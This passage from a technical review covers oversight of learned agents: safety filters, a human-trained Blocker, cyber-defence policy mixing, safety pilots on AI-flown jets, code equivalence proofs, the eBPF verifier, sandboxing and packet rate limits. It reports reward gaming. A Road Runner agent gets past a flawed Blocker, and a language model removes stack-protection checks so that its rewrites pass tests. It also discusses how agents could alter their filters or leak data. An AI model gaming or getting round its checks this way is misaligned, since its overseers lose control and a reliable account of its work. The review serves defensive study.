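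Sometimes no safe action is left. TempestPy then permits the actions with the least risk, even if that risk is above the user's maximum. A control barrier function may have no solution if the safety condition requires harder braking than the motors can provide. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where a solution exists, for systems with linear equations of motion and certain kinds of safety limit. The practical remedy is to intervene earlier, while the system still has options, but this means interfering more often.

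The last failure occurs when the filter relies on the same faulty sensors as the agent. If the cart is 0.2 metres from the wall but its only distance sensor reads 2 metres, the agent asks for 3 m/s and the filter permits 1 m/s. If the agent gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 runs and the filter independently misses one dangerous command in 1,000, a dangerous command gets through once in a million runs. But if one bad sensor causes both errors, that rises to once in 1,000 runs, the same as with no filter. Wang and colleagues warn of the same risk when a learned model that evaluates actions shares data or internal representations with the policy that chooses them.

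Auto GCAS checks the systems it depends on and won't start a recovery if one has failed. This prevents a broken navigation unit from making the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground, but it leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears. A second, different kind of sensor would let a filter keep working through such a fault.

### A person who blocks actions

If nobody can write the rule down, a person can watch the agent and block any action that looks disastrous. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. The researchers decided that the agent must never move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. One researcher watched every frame for about four and a half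 hours. When the agent was about to break one of these rules, the researcher substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

The researchers used these decisions to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would have stopped. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed. They set its alarm threshold low, accepting unnecessary blocks to miss as few disasters as possible.

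In Pong and Space Invaders, the supervised agents learned to play well without causing any disasters, while unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. The researchers had chosen disasters that a person could prevent at the last moment. A mistake that led to disaster hundreds of frames later would have been much harder to recognise.

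Penalties without blocking didn't work as well. Agents trained this way learned to avoid most disasters but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. An overseer therefore couldn't safely remove the filter just because the agent seemed to have learned the rule.

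### Where the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, the agent could earn more points by exploiting mistakes in the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers think the Blocker missed the danger because this position looked too different from its training examples.

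The agent found this trick by trial and error, like the robot hand that blocked the camera's view. Any filter that makes errors is at risk if the agent can earn more reward by getting past it.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is one fiftieth of the rate without supervision (0.005) but still one death every 10,000 frames.

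### How much labour it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of example disasters the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations per example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Collecting examples takes longer with a safer agent because it attempts fewer disasters. An agent that has already learned to avoid them attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days.

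The researchers suggest making the agent seek out disasters early in training, or calling the person only when the agent nears danger or meets an unfamiliar situation. The second option needs a detector that never misses a new kind of disaster. Human speed is a harder limit. Saunders and colleagues assume that nobody can judge an observation in less than a tenth of a second, and Amin and colleagues' robot would have sent five commands to each joint in that time.

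Later methods automate more of the work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent alongside a robot's policy to decide when to intervene, what the robot should do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. This saves labour, but the second agent is also a learned system whose decisions may be hard to read, and it can make mistakes.

### Changing a cyber-defence agent's priorities

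Two designs from 2026 apply these ideas to agents that defend computer networks, where the right action depends on what the organisation most wants to protect. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained agents in a modified version of CAGE 2 with 16 computers. They deliberately left three important servers out of the reward, and the agents failed to protect them. Instead of retraining the agents, the researchers mixed each agent's choices with those of a second policy that favours actions protecting the neglected servers:

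$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

An operator sets α between 0 and 1. If the trained agent has a 5% chance of restoring the database server and the second policy has a 60% chance, setting α to 0.5 gives a combined chance of 32.5%. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when it observes that an attacker has affected a relevant server, and to 0 otherwise.

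When the adaptive version was set to protect confidentiality or data integrity, losses of that kind fell almost to zero within 20 steps. Protecting the availability of services was harder because it involved all three servers. The original reward fell because protecting these servers left less time for the rest of the network. Retraining agents with a bonus for protecting the servers worked well with 16 computers, but at the largest network sizes, up to 61 computers, the agents mostly went back to ignoring the servers. The mixed policies kept choosing protective actions at every size.

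Like most detectors that monitor trajectories, the adaptive version reacts only after the damage has begun. If an attacker takes over a server at one step, the defender notices at the next. Mixing policies also doesn't provide the kind of guarantee a shield does. With α at 0.5, a harmful action keeps at least half of its original probability. All these results come from simulated attackers.

### Asking a person when two policies disagree

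*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system designed to refer uncertain decisions to a person. The system learns cause-and-effect relationships from security records and turns them into a map of permitted steps, so that the agent has to gather evidence before it does anything disruptive. Two policies then assess the case, one that tries to stop threats and a more cautious one that challenges the first one's proposals. The system calculates a score from how closely the policies agree, how strong the evidence is and how good the explanation is. This score helps determine whether the system acts alone or refers the decision to a person.

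On CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that roughly 85% of the test cases were attacks, so on an ordinary network, where attacks are rare, most of its alarms could be false. The score rose with the strength of the evidence and the agreement between the policies. This makes the score a reasonable basis for deciding when to ask a person, but it doesn't show that people make good decisions about the cases they receive. Two policies that read the same misleading records may also agree and both be wrong.

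### AI-flown fighter aircraft

AI agents have flown fighter aircraft with a human pilot ready to take over, but nearly all the public evidence comes from the organisations running the tests. The US defence research agency DARPA described the first flights in *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, AI agents from four organisations flew the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. The programme's manager reported no major problems, but some differences from the simulation results.

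In 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force news article. Kohler also reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

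This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, the absence of takeovers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with pilots needing to take over in up to 13% of flights. The article doesn't say how often pilots took control in other tests. It reports the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from a collision, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

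The VENOM programme has extended such tests to standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several AI agents, and eventually to have pilots direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. A cockpit switch would then no longer be enough, because one person would have to supervise several aircraft from a distance.

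Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, a trade-press article from November 2026, reports that the Swedish manufacturer Saab has also flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range. Saab says it built in safety and control from the start, but the article doesn't explain how a pilot takes over or report any failures. Independent evidence would include how many takeovers there were, why they happened and how long each one took, preferably from an evaluator with access to the flight records.

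### Data-centre cooling

Cooling a data centre is much slower, so an operator can use several layers of protection. In 2018, DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling in some of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best ones that met its safety limits. It rejected settings if its predictions were too uncertain. It then checked its choice against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checked it against a separate set of limits. Operators could switch from AI control back to conventional automatic rules at any time.

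The second check is useful because it doesn't depend on the neural networks being right, although it could still fail if both systems relied on the same broken thermometer. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, even though it had restricted the system to a narrow range of settings. Like the military reports, this is the developer's own account. DeepMind did not say how often the local controls rejected a setting or operators took over.

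## Checking and confining packets and machine code

If a robot receives 50 commands a second, a filter has 20 milliseconds to judge each one. There is rarely such a deadline for checking machine code that an agent writes. The operator can store the finished program, test it for a week, try to prove properties of it, and delete it if anything looks wrong. If the program is meant to replace a slower one, the slower one can keep running in the meantime. A filter can also hold back a packet, but only briefly, because a long delay defeats the purpose of sending it.

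### A routine that fails on one input

Suppose an agent has to speed up a routine that checks whether a 32-bit number is a power of two. The original routine counts the 1s in the number's binary form and returns true if there is exactly one. The agent's version subtracts 1 from the number and returns true if the number and the result have no 1s in the same position. For 8, it compares 1000 with 0111 and returns true. For 12, it compares 1100 with 1011, finds a shared 1 and returns false. This takes only a few instructions and is correct for every number except 0. Because 0 has no 1s to share, the new routine wrongly returns true.

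A test runs both routines on chosen inputs and compares the answers. A million random inputs would have only about one chance in 4,300 of including 0. An equivalence proof covers every input. To look for one, a solver searches for a counterexample:

$$\exists x:\; P(x) \neq Q(x)$$

Here $P$ is the original routine and $Q$ the replacement. The solver would return $x = 0$. If the agent added a check for 0, the solver could show that no counterexample exists, which proves the two routines equivalent. A computer could also try all 4.3 billion inputs to this routine, but a routine with two 64-bit inputs has about $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations, too many to try.

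The solver works with a formal model, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. If the model omits something, such as how long an instruction takes, the proof doesn't cover it. These checks apply to the program, not to the policy that wrote it, so retraining the agent doesn't invalidate them.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaDev to write short sorting routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a game in which each action adds one assembly instruction, the readable form of a machine instruction, to the program. The reward combined correctness on test inputs with speed, measured by the number of instructions or the actual running time.

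AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46. One of the savings comes from computing the smaller of A and B where the standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C. This is safe because an earlier step has already put B and C in order, so C is never smaller than B. But a reviewer has to read the whole routine to see that. On its own, this part looks like a mistake, because if A were 2, B were 3 and C were 1, it would output 2, 3 and 2, losing the 1.

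For routines this small, tests can be as good as a proof. A program that only compares and moves numbers does the same thing with 1, 2, 3 as with 10, 20, 30. Three numbers have only 13 orderings, including ties, so 13 tests can cover every input. AlphaDev also wrote a routine for decoding compactly stored whole numbers, which ran about three times faster than the human version. AlphaDev's reward for correctness on this routine was based on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, which is much weaker evidence.

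Before release, Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++, which programmers can read more easily, and sent them for review. The routines then became part of a standard C++ library with millions of users. Reviewers can check 17 instructions line by line, but checking thousands this way is much harder.

### When passing the tests earns the reward

Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, trained a language model to speed up longer assembly programs, averaging about 130 lines. The starting point was the output of gcc, a widely used compiler, at its highest standard optimisation level. The reward for a rewrite $Q$ of program $P$ was

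$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any test fails} \\ t(P)/t(Q) & \text{if every test passes} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is the running time. A rewrite that passed every test and cut the time from three seconds to two would earn 1.5. Training raised the share of 200 new programs for which the model's rewrite passed every test from 61.4% to 95.0%. The average speed-up rose from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Failed or slower rewrites counted as 1 in that average, because an operator could simply keep the original.

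The 95.0% is a test result and doesn't show that the rewrites are equivalent to the originals. Each program had about nine tests, which ran 96.2% of its lines on average, but running a line once doesn't show that it works for every value. For example, the agent's power-of-two routine has no branches, so a single test with the number 8 would run all of it. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers for assembly couldn't handle the complex control flow in their programs.

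They also examined rewrites by Claude Opus 4, a general-purpose model without SuperCoder's training. In about a quarter of the rewrites that passed every test, the model had removed a stack-protection check, which stops a program if a memory error has overwritten nearby data. Ordinary tests never trigger this check, so removing it saves time without changing any output. The analysis didn't cover SuperCoder's own rewrites, but nothing in its reward would discourage the same shortcut. An equivalence proof would catch the missing check only if the formal model included what happens after a memory error.

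### What agents have proved about real software

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, required a proof with every rewrite. They cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that one optimisation system had accepted. In their experiments, AI agents worked in Lean, a language for writing both programs and computer-checked proofs about them. The existing function served as the specification, and the agent had to prove that its version returned the same result for every valid input.

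The proof checker ran in a fresh copy of the project. This stopped an agent from altering the original function, adding convenient assumptions, or submitting a different program from the one in its proof.

In one case, the original function found the longest rising sequence in a list by trying combinations, so each extra number could double the work. The agent's version used a table and ran more than 4,000 times faster. Its proof covers lists of any length. The median speed-up across the study's 189 standalone functions was only 1.12 times.

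To test whole applications, the researchers first had agents translate C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. Other agents then looked for functions to speed up in 17 of the translations. The evidence differs for each part of this work:

| Part of the work | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Faster versions of 156 of the 189 standalone functions | Proved equivalent to the originals |
| 92 faster functions in the 17 applications | Proved equivalent to the Lean functions they replaced |
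| Translations of 40 programs into Lean | Passed 87.68% of hidden tests that the originals passed |
| File access, network access and calls to other languages | Outside the proofs |
| Lean's compiler and runtime software | Trusted without proof |
| Speed | Measured on selected workloads |

The faster functions therefore match the Lean translations, but a translation may not match the original program. The Lean version of the file-compression program 7zip passed only 62.74% of its hidden tests. Even after optimisation, the 17 translated applications ran at about a seventh of the speed of the originals. The results show that agents can produce useful proofs, but an operator would not yet want to replace the original programs with these translations.

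Ye and colleagues also describe how to use a fast function that is correct only under some condition. The program checks the condition on each call and runs the original function if the condition isn't met. For the power-of-two routine, the condition would be that the number isn't 0.

### Checking programs before the kernel runs them

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the machine's memory and hardware. Its extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF) lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to inspect packets as they arrive. A memory error in one of these programs could crash or compromise the whole machine, so the eBPF verifier checks every program before the kernel runs it.

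The verifier checks a program without running it. It follows the possible paths through the code and, according to the Linux kernel documentation, tracks the range of values that could be in each register and stack slot, where the program keeps the values it is working on. It rejects the program unless it can establish that memory accesses stay within bounds, calls to kernel functions have valid arguments, and the program will finish. In x86 code, the same bytes can change meaning if the processor starts reading one byte later. BPF avoids this problem because a BPF program can jump only to the start of an instruction.

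The verifier can reject safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. If the first piece takes up 300 bytes, the program limits the second to 500, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier tracks the second piece's starting point and length separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates that the program might write as far as byte 1,600. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) found 72 changes in popular projects where developers had revised safe programs because the verifier rejected them.

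### Adding an equivalence check

The verifier doesn't compare a program with the one it replaces. *EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shortens BPF programs and adds this comparison. The tool uses systematic search instead of a learned policy, but the same checks could apply to rewrites that an agent proposes.

EPSO takes a short sequence of instructions and searches for a more efficient one that gives the same results on a set of test cases. It first checks the candidate against the verifier's rules, then uses a solver to look for an input that makes the two sequences behave differently. If the solver finds one, EPSO adds it to the test cases and searches again.

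Both checks are necessary because the verifier can reject a rewrite that is equivalent to the original. For example, replacing two one-byte writes with a single two-byte write leaves the same data in memory, but the verifier rejects it if the address isn't properly aligned. Zhu and colleagues found 795 reusable rewrite rules and made programs 24.37% smaller on average. They also report a 6.60% reduction in running time on six programs, but estimated it by adding up typical times for each instruction.

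### What can pass these checks

An equivalence proof does not normally cover timing. A routine proved equivalent can still return the right answer too late for a network controller to use, or reveal something about secret values because its running time depends on them.

The checking software may also have faults. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 cases of eBPF faults from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 were in the compiler that turns an accepted program into machine code, and 1,851 were in the runtime, the part of the kernel that the program uses while it runs. Most of the records are fixes by kernel developers, so they show where people found faults, not how often attackers used them. An accepted program therefore still depends on a lot of software besides the verifier.

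Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an experimental addition to the kernel that accepts outside proofs when the verifier can't establish a program's safety by itself. Some of the bugs could have let unsafe programs through. They wrote a replacement and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. That proof still assumes that the verifier generates the right conditions to prove and that the compiler translates the replacement correctly.

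Finally, the specification may be wrong. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) describes a packet program that was supposed to let certain packets through but dropped them. It returned the number 2, which means "pass" at one point in the kernel's packet processing and "drop" at the point where this program ran. The verifier accepted it because dropping a packet doesn't endanger the kernel. An optimiser that preserved the program's behaviour exactly would have preserved the bug.

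Dasu and colleagues used a language model to translate 115 BPF programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and proved 109 of the translations equivalent under stated conditions. When a translation differed from its original, their system had to determine whether the translation was wrong or had corrected a mistake in the original. They found nine bugs in the originals this way. Their method can catch violations of general rules, such as using the wrong return code, but it cannot check whether a program does what its author intended.

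### Confining code

Confinement limits what code can do even if nobody has proved anything about the code. An operator also needs confinement during testing, because testing runs the code.

Memory isolation gives each program its own area of memory. The processor checks every access, so a program can't read or change another program's data unless the operating system permits it. To open a file or send a packet, the program must make a system call to the kernel, and a filter can block these calls. Linux does this with seccomp, which the Linux kernel documentation lists among the uses of BPF. A sorting routine needs almost no system calls, so the operator can block nearly all of them without knowing how the routine works. A seccomp filter can stop a program from opening files, but it can't read a file's name, so it can't by itself permit one file and block another.

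A virtual machine runs a complete operating system on simulated hardware. If the code damages that system, the operator can delete the virtual machine and start again from a clean copy. The operator can also limit the virtual machine's memory and processor time so that a faulty program can't use up all of the computer's.

All these barriers depend on software and hardware that may have faults, and programs on the same machine may leak some information to each other through shared components. Confining code during testing gives no protection after its release. AlphaDev's sorting routines run inside other people's programs, with the same access as those programs, so they needed to be correct as well as safe to test.

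### Limits on packets

A packet's contents, or payload, may be encrypted or mean nothing to a person. But the network still needs readable addresses to deliver it, and a filter can measure its size and the time it was sent. An operator can set fixed limits on all three, whereas an anomaly detector only estimates how unusual the traffic is.

| Control | What it uses | What it can enforce | Harm that can remain |
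|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | The absence of any route out | No packet reaches an outside machine | Damage to machines inside |
| Allow-list | Addresses, ports and protocol | Packets go only to listed services | A harmful request to a listed service |
| Rate limit | Packet sizes and times | Traffic stays below a set volume | A small harmful request or a slow leak of data |

One common rate limiter, the token bucket, gives the agent an allowance that refills at $r$ bytes a second, up to a maximum of $B$. Sending a packet uses up allowance equal to its size, and a packet that exceeds the remaining allowance has to wait or is lost. In any period of $T$ seconds, the number of bytes sent, $N(T)$, therefore satisfies

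$$N(T) \le B + rT$$

With a refill rate of 1,000 bytes a second and a maximum of 10,000, the agent can send at most 70,000 bytes in a minute, whatever its policy does. But it could send about 86 megabytes in a day, enough to copy thousands of text files. If 1,000 agents were each allowed a megabyte a second and all sent that much to the same server, the server would receive a gigabyte a second, so the operator may need a limit there too.

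The controls should run on a separate device, or at least outside the agent's virtual machine, because an agent with full control of its own machine could otherwise change the rules. The filter also needs testing, because it may contain mistakes, as did the BPF program that dropped packets it should have passed.

### Why a permitted packet can still do harm

Suppose an allow-list lets an agent contact a customer database, and the agent sends one packet to read a record and another to delete it. Both packets can have the same destination, size and timing, and if they are encrypted, the network filter can't tell them apart. Blocking the database would prevent the deletion but also stop the agent from doing its job. A better control is a database account that lets the agent read records but not delete them, since the database has to decrypt each request anyway.

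A permitted destination can also pass data on. A file-sharing service on the allow-list might send the agent's files to someone who isn't on it, and a single address may serve many unrelated customers. The list controls only which machine receives a packet next, so the operator has to know what that machine will do with it.

A congestion controller such as Sage chooses only how fast to send packets, not what they contain. A rate limit can stop it from flooding a link, but not from sending far too little after occasional packet loss. A fixed minimum rate could make real congestion worse, so sending too little needs corrective rules like REGUARD's.
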